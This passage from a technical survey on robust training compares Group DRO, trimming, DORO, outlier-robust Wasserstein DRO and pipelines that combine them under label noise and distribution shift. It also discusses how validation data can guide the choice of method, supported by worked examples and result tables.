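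With standard training, both methods fitted almost every training example, and Group DRO made no difference on CelebA. Penalties 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength stopped the networks from fitting everything. ERM then fitted the large groups at the expense of the small ones, while Group DRO didn't. The 79-point gap on Waterbirds with early stopping exaggerates the benefit because early stopping made ERM much worse. Compared with ERM's best result in the table, the gain is 26 points.

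The first row also shows that the objective can still matter when a network fits every training example. Both networks had 100% training accuracy on Waterbirds, yet Group DRO was 17 points better on the worst group, probably because its weighting affected which features the network learned before it fitted everything. The theory for very wide networks leaves out this effect.

Zhai and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a penalty must worsen the fit to the training data to change the network's predictions substantially. If the regularised network's training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, plus the width term.

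This makes the strength of the weighting hard to control. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on squared parameters restored some of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They object that a weight's effect then depends on a seemingly unrelated setting. Someone who wants one group to count four times as much as another has no obvious way to choose the right penalty or stopping time.

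### Removing an example or only delaying it

The same reasoning suggests that some kinds of optimistic training are less effective, because a small positive weight may only delay the network in fitting a wrong label. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) similarly finds that weights affect how fast training converges on separable data.

Suppose a linear model has perpendicular inputs of length 1, squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies the error on an example by $1-0.1q$, where $q$ is the example's weight. The error halves in about seven steps at a weight of 1 and in about 690 steps at a weight of 0.01, but it goes to zero in both cases.

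Giving an example a weight of exactly zero has a lasting effect, because the network never has to fit that example. Trimming and Rockafellian relaxation can therefore change the final model even if the network fits all the remaining examples. But they must identify the wrong labels before the network memorises them, which is why Shen and Sanghavi also needed early stopping.

Soft weights can have the same effect if they fall fast enough. If the weight in the example starts at 1 and halves at every step, about 81% of the original error is never removed. Generalised cross-entropy may or may not have this effect, because its weight on a wrong label shrinks if similar examples lower the label's probability, but grows if the network starts to memorise the label.

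Removing examples also works when the goal is to protect a small group. Byrd and Lipton found that dropping examples from one class did change a network's predictions, and that reweighting couldn't undo the change. Wang and colleagues report that discarding examples from the larger groups was a strong baseline. However, this can discard most of the data. Balancing the four Waterbirds groups this way would leave only 224 of the 4,795 images.

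### Making the weights last

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading effect of importance weights to the exponential tail of cross-entropy, not to the size of the network. They replace this tail with one that falls like $1/m^a$, where $m$ is the margin and $a$ is a positive constant. The new loss still approaches zero, but slowly enough for the importance weights to keep their influence.

Take two examples with perpendicular inputs of equal length, and give the second a weight of $w$. With $a=1$, a linear classifier without an intercept approaches the direction that minimises $1/m_1+w/m_2$ for parameters of fixed length, and the solution has

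$$\frac{m_2}{m_1}=w^{1/3}.$$

A weight of 8 makes the second margin twice the first, however long training lasts. With cross-entropy, the ratio approaches 1. The cube root also helps explain why their guarantee requires a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the smaller class when the other class has $\tau$ times as many examples. The usual correction would be $\tau$.

The tests used networks that fitted all their training data, with an imbalanced set of cat and dog images and a small part of CelebA. The loss improved accuracy over reweighted cross-entropy by up to nine percentage points. This is good evidence that the shape of the loss matters, but early stopping also helped, and a carefully tuned alternative was two points better on the cat and dog images.

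Słowik and Bottou suggest treating regularisation as a change to the data that replaces each example with a small cloud of perturbed inputs. Suppose two examples at 0 and 1 have different labels. Any threshold between them classifies both correctly, so their weights don't matter. If we add normal noise with standard deviation 0.5 to the inputs, the clouds overlap and every threshold makes some errors. The best threshold is 0.5 with equal weights, but about 0.85 if the example at 0 counts four times as much. DRO and rebalancing then have an effect again.

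Another option is to retrain only the last layer, as AFR does. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes retraining the classifier in a second stage as a prominent approach to group robustness. A single layer on fixed features has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it is less likely to fit every example. But it can only use features the network has already learned.

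### Recent tests

Newer experiments show that the objective still affects networks, though often modestly. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by about five points over ERM in the 2026 Waterbirds tests by Hanselle and colleagues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways of correcting networks that had learned a misleading shortcut, mostly with 800 training examples. Group DRO generally helped more than retraining the last layer, but less than two more specialised methods. On one artificial dataset, the original network misclassified nearly all the minority examples, while Group DRO got about half right.

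Some reported gains may come from weak baselines. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study that found reweighting no better than ERM on most real datasets and attributed earlier successes to poorly tuned ERM.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) shows a different problem in structured prediction, where a model outputs several related labels. Standard DRO reduced the average group loss compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but it lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.11 points on the main labels and 1.35 on the finer ones. A modified reweighting scheme with more stable weights raised both scores by 1.13 points. So DRO changed what the model learned, but reducing the group loss didn't improve its predictions.

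## Combining stances in one training pipeline

A trainer who expects both wrong labels and a distribution shift can be optimistic about which training examples are correctly labeled, and pessimistic about which of those will become more common. But both steps often rank examples by the same losses, so a mistake in the optimistic step carries over to the pessimistic one.

### Trimming before taking the worst case

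After seeing label errors destabilise DRO on COMPAS, Zhai and colleagues designed a method called DORO, for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. Its objective is

$$\min_h\;\inf_{P'}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U(P')}R(h;Q)\quad\text{with}\quad P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon B\;\text{ for some }B.$$

The infimum is over ways to remove a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution, and the supremum is the worst case over an ambiguity set around what remains. The CVaR version drops the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses, then averages the losses over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the rest.

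If five examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.0, the worst half contains 2.5 examples and averages $(4.0+0.4+0.5\times0.3)/2.5=1.82$. Most of that average comes from the one large loss. If we drop that example first, the worst half of the remaining four averages 0.35.

The result depends on whether the adversary or the trainer acts first. If the adversary first doubles the weight of the worst half and the trainer then deletes a fifth of the reweighted distribution, half of the outlier's new weight remains and the result is 1.275.

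Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch and compute the loss on each example.
2. Set aside the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses, rounded down to a whole number of examples.
3. Find the threshold $\eta$ that gives the CVaR of the remaining losses.
4. Take a gradient step to reduce that CVaR.

Zhai and colleagues point out that, unlike iterative trimming, this method needs no retraining, discards no examples permanently and works on data that arrive over time. However, the rounding in step 2 matters when $\varepsilon$ is small. At $\varepsilon=0.005$, step 2 removes nothing from a batch of fewer than 200 examples, so the update is the same as in ordinary CVaR training.

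The main guarantee concerns the model $\hat h$ that minimises the DORO objective exactly. Suppose the $2k$-th moment of its loss on clean data is at most $\sigma_{2k}^{2k}$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat h;P^*)-\inf_h\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(h;P^*)\le C\,\sigma_{2k}\,\varepsilon^{1-1/(2k)},$$

where $C$ depends on $\alpha$ and $k$. With a bounded second moment the error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and with a bounded fourth moment it is of order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this dependence on $\varepsilon$ in general.

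They also bound the average clean loss of every group with a share of at least $\alpha$. It is at most three times the DORO objective or

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

whichever is larger, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the mean squared loss. This second term is a floor that training can't lower, and it is often too high to be useful. A group with share $\alpha$ can never have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, so the bound adds information only if $\varepsilon$ is below roughly $\alpha/9$. For the smallest group in CelebA, with a share of 0.8% and $\varepsilon=0.005$, the floor is about $27\sigma$, while the loss can't exceed about $11\sigma$ anyway.

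The test results are more encouraging. The table shows worst-group accuracy for CVaR and for DRO with a $\chi^2$ divergence, each with and without trimming.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR, trimmed | $\chi^2$ | $\chi^2$, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

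Trimming helped in all six comparisons, but on the two large datasets only CVaR's gain on CelebA was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Trimming also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 percentage points for CVaR, and from 8.9 to 1.6 for $\chi^2$.

The comparison slightly favours DORO because Zhai and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ for the best worst-group accuracy, and DORO has one more setting to tune than DRO. They also used group labels to decide which version of each model to keep. The best $\alpha$ on CelebA was 0.25, about thirty times the smallest group's share, so the theory gives little help in choosing it. Protecting the worst group also lowered average accuracy on CelebA, from 95.0% with ERM to 82.2% with trimmed $\chi^2$.

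DORO also can't separate mislabelled examples from rare ones with the same loss. In the Waterbirds example with 10% label noise, a model that relies on the background has a high loss on 672 images, of which 456 are mislabelled. Trimming a tenth of the training set removes 480 images. If the high-loss images all have similar losses, about 130 of the 192 that remain are mislabelled, and the worst-case step gives them extra weight.

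### Two sanity checks

Li and colleagues (2025) treat contamination and shift together and propose two sanity checks for methods of this kind. Such a method should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift, and to DRO when there is no contamination.

DORO's objective passes both, because it becomes the trimmed loss at $\alpha=1$ and CVaR at $\varepsilon=0$. Li and colleagues object to its theory instead. Nobody has shown that the algorithm gets close to the minimiser, and they find the assumptions behind the guarantees so unusual that the guarantees don't reproduce the classical results when there is no shift. DORO's main bound does rest on an assumption about the learned model's losses, whereas results in robust statistics usually rest on assumptions about the data.

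Other methods put contamination and shift into a single ambiguity set. Chan and colleagues study one such set, which combines Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation. If we ignore sampling error, its adversary can move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability anywhere. With the five losses and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the adversary moves the weight from the example with a loss of 0.1 to the largest possible loss, and the outlier keeps its full weight. A trainer who expects 5% contamination and a later shift of up to 5% must allow 10% in total, and the adversary can put all of it on new outliers unless the trainer restricts the clean distribution.

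Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, which Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee proposed in 2023, changes the distance instead:

$$W_{p,\varepsilon}(P,Q)=\inf_{\mathrm{TV}(P',P)\le\varepsilon}W_p(P',Q).$$

Suppose we may change a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability arbitrarily before measuring the Wasserstein distance. If contamination changed at most that fraction and the later shift is at most $\rho$, the test distribution is within $\rho$ of the training distribution under this modified distance. The worst-case loss over the ball of radius $\rho$ around the training distribution therefore covers both contamination and shift.

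Li and colleagues object that the method fails the first check because its tractable version becomes CVaR when there is no shift. They also object that its error bound can grow with the number of dimensions, and that the worst case is infinite when estimating a mean with squared loss if $p<2$.

The last objection is the weakest, because plain Wasserstein DRO has the same problem with squared loss. Li and colleagues avoid it only by restricting their own method to losses that grow at most linearly. The failed check is more serious, as the five losses show:

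| Objective | Value | Weight on the loss of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Trimmed loss, dropping one example | 0.25 | 0 |
| CVaR over the worst half | 1.82 | 0.40 |
| DORO, dropping one example, then the worst half | 0.35 | 0 |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein, tractable version, $\varepsilon=0.2$, no shift | 1.225 | 0.25 |
| Total variation set, $\varepsilon=0.2$, largest possible loss 5 | 1.98 | 0.20 |

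A trainer who uses the Wasserstein method against contamination alone gives the outlier more weight than ERM does.

### Keeping contamination out of the ambiguity set

Li and colleagues centre the ambiguity set on the clean distribution and treat contamination as a separate estimation problem. An adversary inspects the clean sample and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it with anything. From this corrupted sample, the trainer tries to solve

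$$\min_w\;\max_{Q:\,W_1(P^*,Q)\le\rho}R(w;Q).$$

The method covers linear models with a convex loss whose slope never exceeds some $\zeta$, such as absolute error or the logistic loss. If the shift changes inputs but not labels, the method becomes the coefficient penalty described earlier, and the worst-case loss is exactly $R(w;P^*)+\rho\,\zeta\,\|w\|_*$. The penalty doesn't depend on the data, so the clean average loss $R(w;P^*)$ is the only term left to estimate.

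To do this, Li and colleagues write the convex loss as the largest of many straight lines:

$$\ell(w\cdot x_i)=\max_{|a_i|\le\zeta}\{a_i\,(w\cdot x_i)-\ell^*(a_i)\}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the slope of a line and $\ell^*(a_i)$ fixes its height. For given slopes, the coefficients interact with the inputs only through the weighted mean $\frac1n\sum_i a_ix_i$, so the algorithm can replace this mean with an estimate that resists outliers:

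1. Start with all coefficients at zero.
2. Multiply each input by its slope, extrapolated from recent rounds, and robustly estimate the mean of the results.
3. Update the coefficients using this estimate and the penalty.
4. Update the slopes using the new predictions, and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, average the coefficients from all the rounds.

Step 2 computes the robust estimate in its own loop, which finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, lowers the weights of the points farthest out in that direction, and repeats until it has removed a total weight of about $2\varepsilon$. The loop identifies outliers by position rather than by loss, so an ordinary input with a wrong label may stay in the data. The limit on the slope keeps such an example from changing the model much.

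If the variance of the clean inputs is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the worst-case loss of the resulting model exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\zeta\,\sigma\,\|w^*\|_2\,\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $w^*$ is the optimal model. Cutting contamination from 4% to 1% thus halves the bound. The necessary sample size grows roughly like $d/\varepsilon$ for $d$ dimensions. DORO's bound for CVaR also has order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when the second moment is bounded, but Li and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm achieves theirs.

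This is the cleanest theoretical combination of the two stances, but it solves an easier problem than DORO does. A Wasserstein shift in a linear model never requires more weight on high-loss examples, so the pessimistic step can't amplify the optimistic step's mistakes. For the same reason, the method doesn't help when a small group becomes more common. Li and colleagues leave other ambiguity sets, and the non-convex losses that neural networks need, to later research.

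### When examples have no losses of their own

DORO also requires a separate loss for each example, which survival models often lack. These models predict the time until an event such as a patient's death. The widely used Cox model gives each patient a risk score $f(x_i)$, and its loss compares every patient who dies with all those still under observation at that time. With weights $q_i$, it is

$$-\sum_i q_i\delta_i\Big[f(x_i)-\log\sum_{j:\,y_j\ge y_i}q_j\,e^{f(x_j)}\Big],$$

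where $y_i$ is how long the study observed patient $i$, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if the patient died and 0 if observation ended earlier. Changing one patient's weight changes the terms of other patients, so the trainer can't simply sort and trim.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, from October 2026, solves this with two sets of weights. The outer weights $q'_i$ decide which records to trust, and none may exceed $1/((1-\varepsilon)n)$. The inner weights decide which of them to emphasise, with $q_i\le q'_i/\alpha$. Training alternates between three updates:

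1. Raise the inner weights that increase the total loss most, up to their caps.
2. For records at their caps, estimate how much the loss would rise if the cap were higher, and lower the outer weights where it would rise most.
3. After several rounds of these two updates, adjust the model using the inner weights.

If each example does have its own loss, the objective is the same as DORO's with CVaR.

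In a simulation, 8% of the training records came from a minority group and 2% were outliers. The paper measures accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5. The standard Cox model scored about 0.55 on the worst group, while the combined method reached almost 0.70. Without trimming, the combined method's accuracy fluctuated widely during training.

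The table shows results for linear models on two medical datasets. METABRIC contains data on breast cancer patients, and FLC contains blood tests from the general population. The researchers had reversed the predicted risks of the 2% of training patients with the highest risk and generated new survival times for them. The Brier score measures the error in predicted survival probabilities, so lower is better.

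| Method | METABRIC: worst group | All | Brier | FLC: worst group | All | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Cox | 0.501 | 0.618 | 0.176 | 0.618 | 0.793 | 0.100 |
| Outlier-robust Cox | 0.562 | 0.665 | 0.167 | 0.611 | 0.793 | 0.096 |
| DRO | 0.574 | 0.667 | 0.183 | 0.626 | 0.797 | 0.107 |
| Trimming, then worst case | 0.613 | 0.684 | 0.184 | 0.631 | 0.798 | 0.119 |

On METABRIC, the combination ranked patients better than either stance alone, with settings chosen without any group labels. This is good evidence that the two stances can complement each other. On FLC, the gain for the worst group was far smaller than the variation between runs, and the predicted probabilities were clearly worse. This might be acceptable if a doctor only needs to decide which patients to see first, but the combination should not be used to tell patients their chances of survival.

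### Four stages with separate stances

Hanselle and colleagues assign a stance to each part of the training process. Every batch passes through four stages before a single model update, and the trainer can switch off any stage.

| Stage | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enrich the data | – | Input noise, Mixup | – |
| 2. Perturb the inputs | Move each input to raise its loss | Leave the inputs alone | Move each input to lower its loss |
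| 3. Adjust the labels | Worst label distribution | Label smoothing | Label relaxation |
| 4. Aggregate the losses | Upweight high losses | Average | Upweight low losses |

Stage 1 sets the reference distribution. In stage 2, the pessimistic version takes three gradient steps within a small ball around each input. These steps lengthened a pass through CIFAR-10 from about 7 seconds to 25.

Stage 3 must handle the blended labels that Mixup produces. If $T$ is the blended label, the credal set for label relaxation contains every distribution $q$ with $q\ge(1-\alpha)T$. For an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog, with $\alpha=0.1$, $q$ must assign at least 63% to "cat" and 27% to "dog", and the remaining 10% can be split among any classes.

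Stage 4 divides the batch into cells $g$, each with a mean loss $\ell_g$ and a reference weight $p_g$, and computes

$$\pm\tau\log\sum_g p_g\,e^{\pm\ell_g/\tau}.$$

The plus signs are pessimistic and the minus signs optimistic. This is the exponential tilt from before, with $t=\pm1/\tau$, applied to single examples or known groups. Adding a constant $a_g$ to a group's loss has the same effect as multiplying its reference weight by $e^{a_g/\tau}$ and rescaling, so tuning both is redundant.

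Hanselle and colleagues assign stances by the timing rule. They use pessimism in stage 2 to handle a shift in the test inputs, and optimism in stage 3 to handle noise in the training labels, with label smoothing as a neutral alternative. An optimistic stage 2 would suit contaminated training inputs, and a pessimistic stage 3 would suit labels that change after training, but they tested neither. They have no rule for stage 4, because a high-loss example may be mislabelled or merely rare, so they try both stances and choose between them using validation data.

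This leaves the hardest choice open, and the stages also interact. Suppose a binary classifier gives a wrong recorded label a probability of 1%. The cross-entropy is 4.61, so a pessimistic tilt of $t=1$ gives the example 100 times the weight of one with zero loss. Label relaxation with $\alpha=0.1$ lowers the loss to 3.82, but the example still gets 46 times the weight. Slight optimism about labels therefore doesn't stop a pessimistic stage 4 from giving mislabeled examples heavy weight.

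The pipeline isn't an exact solution of one combined objective either. In stage 2, the adversary raises the plain cross-entropy even when stage 3 uses a different loss. Stage 4 applies only one stance at a time, so the pipeline doesn't include DORO, which trims and then upweights.

### Which combinations add something new

Some combinations are redundant. Hanselle and colleagues call a combination redundant if retuning one of its parts could produce the same model. They analyze redundancy for linear models with squared loss, coefficients $\beta$ and an intercept $b$.

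Suppose we apply Mixup and then add noise of variance $\gamma$ to every feature of the blended inputs. As before, let $c=\mathbb E[\lambda(1-\lambda)]$ and let $\bar r$ be the mean residual. The noise adds a ridge penalty to the Mixup risk:

$$(1-2c)\,R(h;P_n)+2c\,\bar r^{\,2}+\gamma\|\beta\|_2^2.$$

The derivatives of $R(h;P_n)$ and $\bar r^{\,2}$ with respect to the intercept are both $-2\bar r$, so the derivative of the whole objective is also $-2\bar r$. The best intercept therefore makes the mean residual zero, and the middle term disappears. Dividing the rest by $1-2c$ gives

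$$R(h;P_n)+\frac{\gamma}{1-2c}\,\|\beta\|_2^2.$$

This is the objective for input noise alone, with a larger variance. If the blending proportion is uniform between 0 and 1, then $c=1/6$ and Mixup has the same effect as multiplying the noise variance by 1.5. If we add the noise before blending, Mixup has no effect, because it never changes the least-squares solution for a given dataset. For the same reason, adding Mixup to label smoothing has no effect.

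Label smoothing and input noise do produce new solutions together. With labels of $-1$ and $1$, smoothing multiplies every label by some $a<1$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features and $g$ their covariance with the labels. The combined solution is

$$\beta=a\,(\Sigma+\gamma I)^{-1}g.$$

Noise shrinks a coefficient more when its feature has lower variance, whereas smoothing shrinks all coefficients by the same factor. For two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 4, noise with $\gamma=1$ multiplies the coefficients by 0.5 and 0.8, and adding smoothing with $a=0.8$ lowers these factors to 0.4 and 0.64. Neither method alone can produce both factors, because noise would need $\gamma=1.5$ for the first and $\gamma=2.25$ for the second, and smoothing would multiply both coefficients by the same number.

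Label smoothing never changes the sign of a least-squares prediction, so combining it with noise gives the same predicted classes as noise alone and changes only the classifier's confidence.

These results require a model that is linear in its inputs, so that the residual of a blended example is the same blend of the original residuals. They also require squared loss, which makes Mixup's effect depend only on the mean residual and the mean squared residual. Hanselle and colleagues show what happens when either condition fails.

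The cross-entropy case has four examples at $x=-1$, one of them positive, and four at $x=1$, three of them positive. Logistic regression fits these proportions exactly, predicting probabilities of 25% and 75%. When Mixup blends inputs from opposite sides, the average label follows a straight line between these two points, but the logistic curve is not straight. At $x=0.5$, the line is at 62.5% and the curve at 63.4%, so training on the blends makes the curve flatter.

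Mixup also changes the fit of a model that is nonlinear in its input, because a blend of two points on a curve usually lies off the curve, as in the earlier example of $y=x^2$.

The redundancy results also cover only neutral methods, so they don't settle what happens when a trainer mixes stances. With squared loss and an adversary who may move each input by up to $\rho$, the objective is

$$R(h;P_n)+2\rho\,\|\beta\|_*\,\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\rho^2\|\beta\|_*^2.$$

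Hanselle and colleagues state the small-radius version of the formula for a Wasserstein ball of order 1, where the worst-case squared loss is infinite. The formula holds instead for the ball of order $\infty$, which their second stage uses. The middle term depends on the average size of the residuals. Mixup reduces this term by blending positive residuals with negative ones, so even in least squares Mixup may no longer be redundant once an adversary is present. In neural networks, redundancy is even less likely, and the combination with the lowest error in their tests on corrupted images included both Mixup and label smoothing.

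## Can validation data choose the stance?

A trainer can rarely choose among these combinations from theory alone. The stance can instead be tuned like any other setting, by training models with different stances, testing them on held-out validation data and keeping the best. Hanselle and colleagues designed their four-stage pipeline for this. Tuning works only if the model that does best on the validation data also does best in use, and both label noise and distribution shift can prevent that.

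### What in-distribution validation measures

If the validation data come from the same source as the records 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, ERM's estimate of 2 has the lowest average validation loss. This is true whether the 10s are recording errors, in which case 0 is right, or a real group that will grow enough to make 5 the better choice, and collecting more records wouldn't change it.

In-distribution validation estimates the same average risk that ERM minimises. Selecting models this way can catch overfitting, but it doesn't favour models that are robust to a shift missing from the validation data. In Waterbirds, the two minority groups make up 5% of the training images. On validation data with the same proportions, a model that relies entirely on the background would be 95% accurate and beat one that is 90% accurate on every group. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*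 (2023) cites experiments by Idrissi and colleagues in which selection by average accuracy did much worse than selection by worst-group accuracy. Scoring classifiers by the CVaR of their errors doesn't help, because apart from ties it gives the same ranking as average accuracy.

Small datasets may not reveal the best stance even without noise or shift. Gotoh and colleagues simulated an inventory problem in which a slightly optimistic order earned 193 on average, compared with 189 for ERM. They then resampled the data to choose how optimistic or pessimistic to be. This gave the right stance in 49% of trials with 15 past demand figures, no better than chance, and in 88% with 30.

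### Wrong labels in the validation set

Validation labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels and contain the same kinds of error. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that this does little harm if all wrong labels are equally likely. The error rate is a symmetric loss, so uniform noise narrows the gap between two models but keeps their order, as it does in training. Detecting the smaller gap requires more validation data. Suppose there are ten classes, 40% of the labels are wrong, and two models have true error rates of 10% and 12%. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the images, the trainer needs about 1,000 clean labels or a little over 2,000 noisy ones for the gap to reach two standard errors. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) also defends using small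 noisy validation sets.

Other kinds of noise can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 50 of a clinic's 100 patients are sick, and its records miss 40% of the sick ones. Model A misses ten sick patients, while model B wrongly flags eight healthy ones. B makes fewer mistakes, but on average A disagrees with the records on 22 patients and B on 28, so a trainer who validates against the records picks A. A trainer who knows the records' miss rate can correct the validation loss the same way as the training loss and recover the true ranking.

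Toner and Storkey's theory covers only uniform noise, but they report that noisy validation accuracy also worked well for early stopping under other kinds of noise, with six robust losses. Choosing a stance is probably harder than choosing a stopping time, because models trained with different stances make different kinds of mistakes, as A and B do.

The choice also depends on whether validation measures loss or accuracy. Suppose there are two classes and 20% of labels are wrong at random. A model that always assigns the true class 99% probability has a cross-entropy of 0.93 on these labels, while one that assigns it 80% has 0.50, although both classify every example correctly. Unlike selection by accuracy, selection by validation loss therefore penalises trimming and similar methods for being confident in the right answer.

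Validation also uses up examples that could have gone into training. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) track how much a network's predictions on the training set change and stop when the changes are smallest. This typically happens before the network fits many wrong labels. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that another rule that needs no validation data gave accuracy 2 to 7 points higher than early stopping based on 6,000 held-out images. These rules help decide when to stop training but don't help choose a stance.

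### When noise and shift occur together

In-distribution validation would still be useful if models that do well on familiar data also did well on shifted data. Researchers have often found this pattern, which they call accuracy on the line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that label noise can reverse it. They trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label, and trained some of these networks with label noise at a rate of 50%. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, higher accuracy in distribution went with lower accuracy under the shift. The relationship was positive without noise, and positive but weaker when early stopping, regularisation or a smaller network prevented a perfect fit to the noisy labels.

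A network that memorises wrong labels has to use features that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a linear classifier gives an example a score of 1 from its relevant features, and any positive score is correct. It also puts a weight of 0.05 on each of 100 irrelevant features, which are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Together they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the score, so only about 2% of predictions are wrong. If a shift lowers each irrelevant feature by 0.5, the score falls by 2.5 and nearly every prediction is wrong.

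Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that the shift opposes the weights on average. In their simulations, adding more noisy training data raised accuracy in distribution but lowered it under the shift, because the model memorised more wrong labels. A trainer who has to rely on in-distribution validation should therefore be wary of models that fit every noisy label.

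### DomainBed and its successors

The best-known study of this problem is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Domain generalisation means training on several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and predicting in one that was not used for training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used their test suite, DomainBed, to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

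They chose the settings in three ways: on held-out data from the training domains, on each training domain in turn after training on the others, or on data from the test domain. The table shows accuracy for ERM, Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain. Colored MNIST is a set of digits whose colour helps predict the label, but not reliably across domains.

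| Validation data | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | IRM, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | Group DRO, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Left-out training domains | 63.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the three rules. But on Colored MNIST, IRM was nearly 12 points better than ERM with test-domain validation and no better with training-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm for this problem is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings, and that every such method relies on assumptions about the new domain that nobody can test in advance.

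Leaving out training domains gave the worst results, even though it seems closest to the real task. About four fifths of ERM's drop in performance relative to training-domain validation came from Colored MNIST. That dataset has only two training domains, so leaving one out removes much of the training data, as *OoD-Bench* (2021) points out. *OoD-Bench* instead validates on a separate distribution that differs from both the training and test data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) also sets aside a validation environment, and in some experiments gives it a misleading correlation whose strength is between those in training and testing.

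Better rules for validating on the training domains have helped only modestly. The rule in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) improved 8 of 12 algorithms by 0.2 to 3.2 points on one dataset, and 7 of 12 slightly on another. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) defends validating on the test domain because labelling a few examples from it is often feasible. This leaks information about the test domain in a benchmark, but someone training a model for a real application has no reason to avoid using such labels.

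### Thirty-two combinations on corrupted images

Hanselle and colleagues tested how much validation data helps in choosing between robust methods. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on 40,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. They then tested it on 19 types of corruption at medium severity, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. They turned input noise, Mixup, Wasserstein DRO, label smoothing and the exponential tilt on or off, which gave 32 combinations, including plain ERM. Each combination was tried with the same eight sets of strengths, so larger combinations got no extra tuning.

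They then selected the best single method, or the best combination, using clean images, images from the other three corruption groups, or different images from the target group. The table shows the average error on the corrupted test images over three runs.

| Validation images | Selected single method | Selected combination | Wasserstein DRO, only its strength selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.5% |
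| Other corruptions | 16.7% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Target corruptions | 14.0% | 12.2% | 14.2% |

Better validation data helped far more than a wider choice of methods. With clean validation images, allowing combinations of methods reduced the error by only 0.4 points. Switching to validation images with other corruptions reduced it by another 9.2 points.

A trainer who expected the inputs to change after training could have chosen Wasserstein DRO in advance, tuned only its strength on clean images, and reached an error of 19.5%. That is well below either result from choosing the method on clean validation images. The comparison benefits from hindsight, since Mixup and input noise would also have been reasonable guesses and did much worse. Still, it is good evidence that knowing what kind of shift to expect can help more than a large search on the wrong validation data.

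The benefit of shifted validation data varied a lot between the corruption groups. These are the errors of the selected combinations, averaged over the three runs:

| Test corruptions | Clean validation | Other corruptions | Target corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 44.7% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| Blur | 23.2% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| Weather | 14.2% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Digital | 14.0% | 11.9% | 10.0% |

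Nearly two thirds of the average gain from validating on other corruptions came from the noise group. In one run, validating on other corruptions was slightly worse than clean validation for both weather and digital effects. Validating on mild versions of the test shift also helped. Hanselle and colleagues selected on the mildest versions of all the corruptions and tested on the most severe. The error was 27.5%, compared with 41.8% for clean validation and 25.4% for validation on the severe versions.

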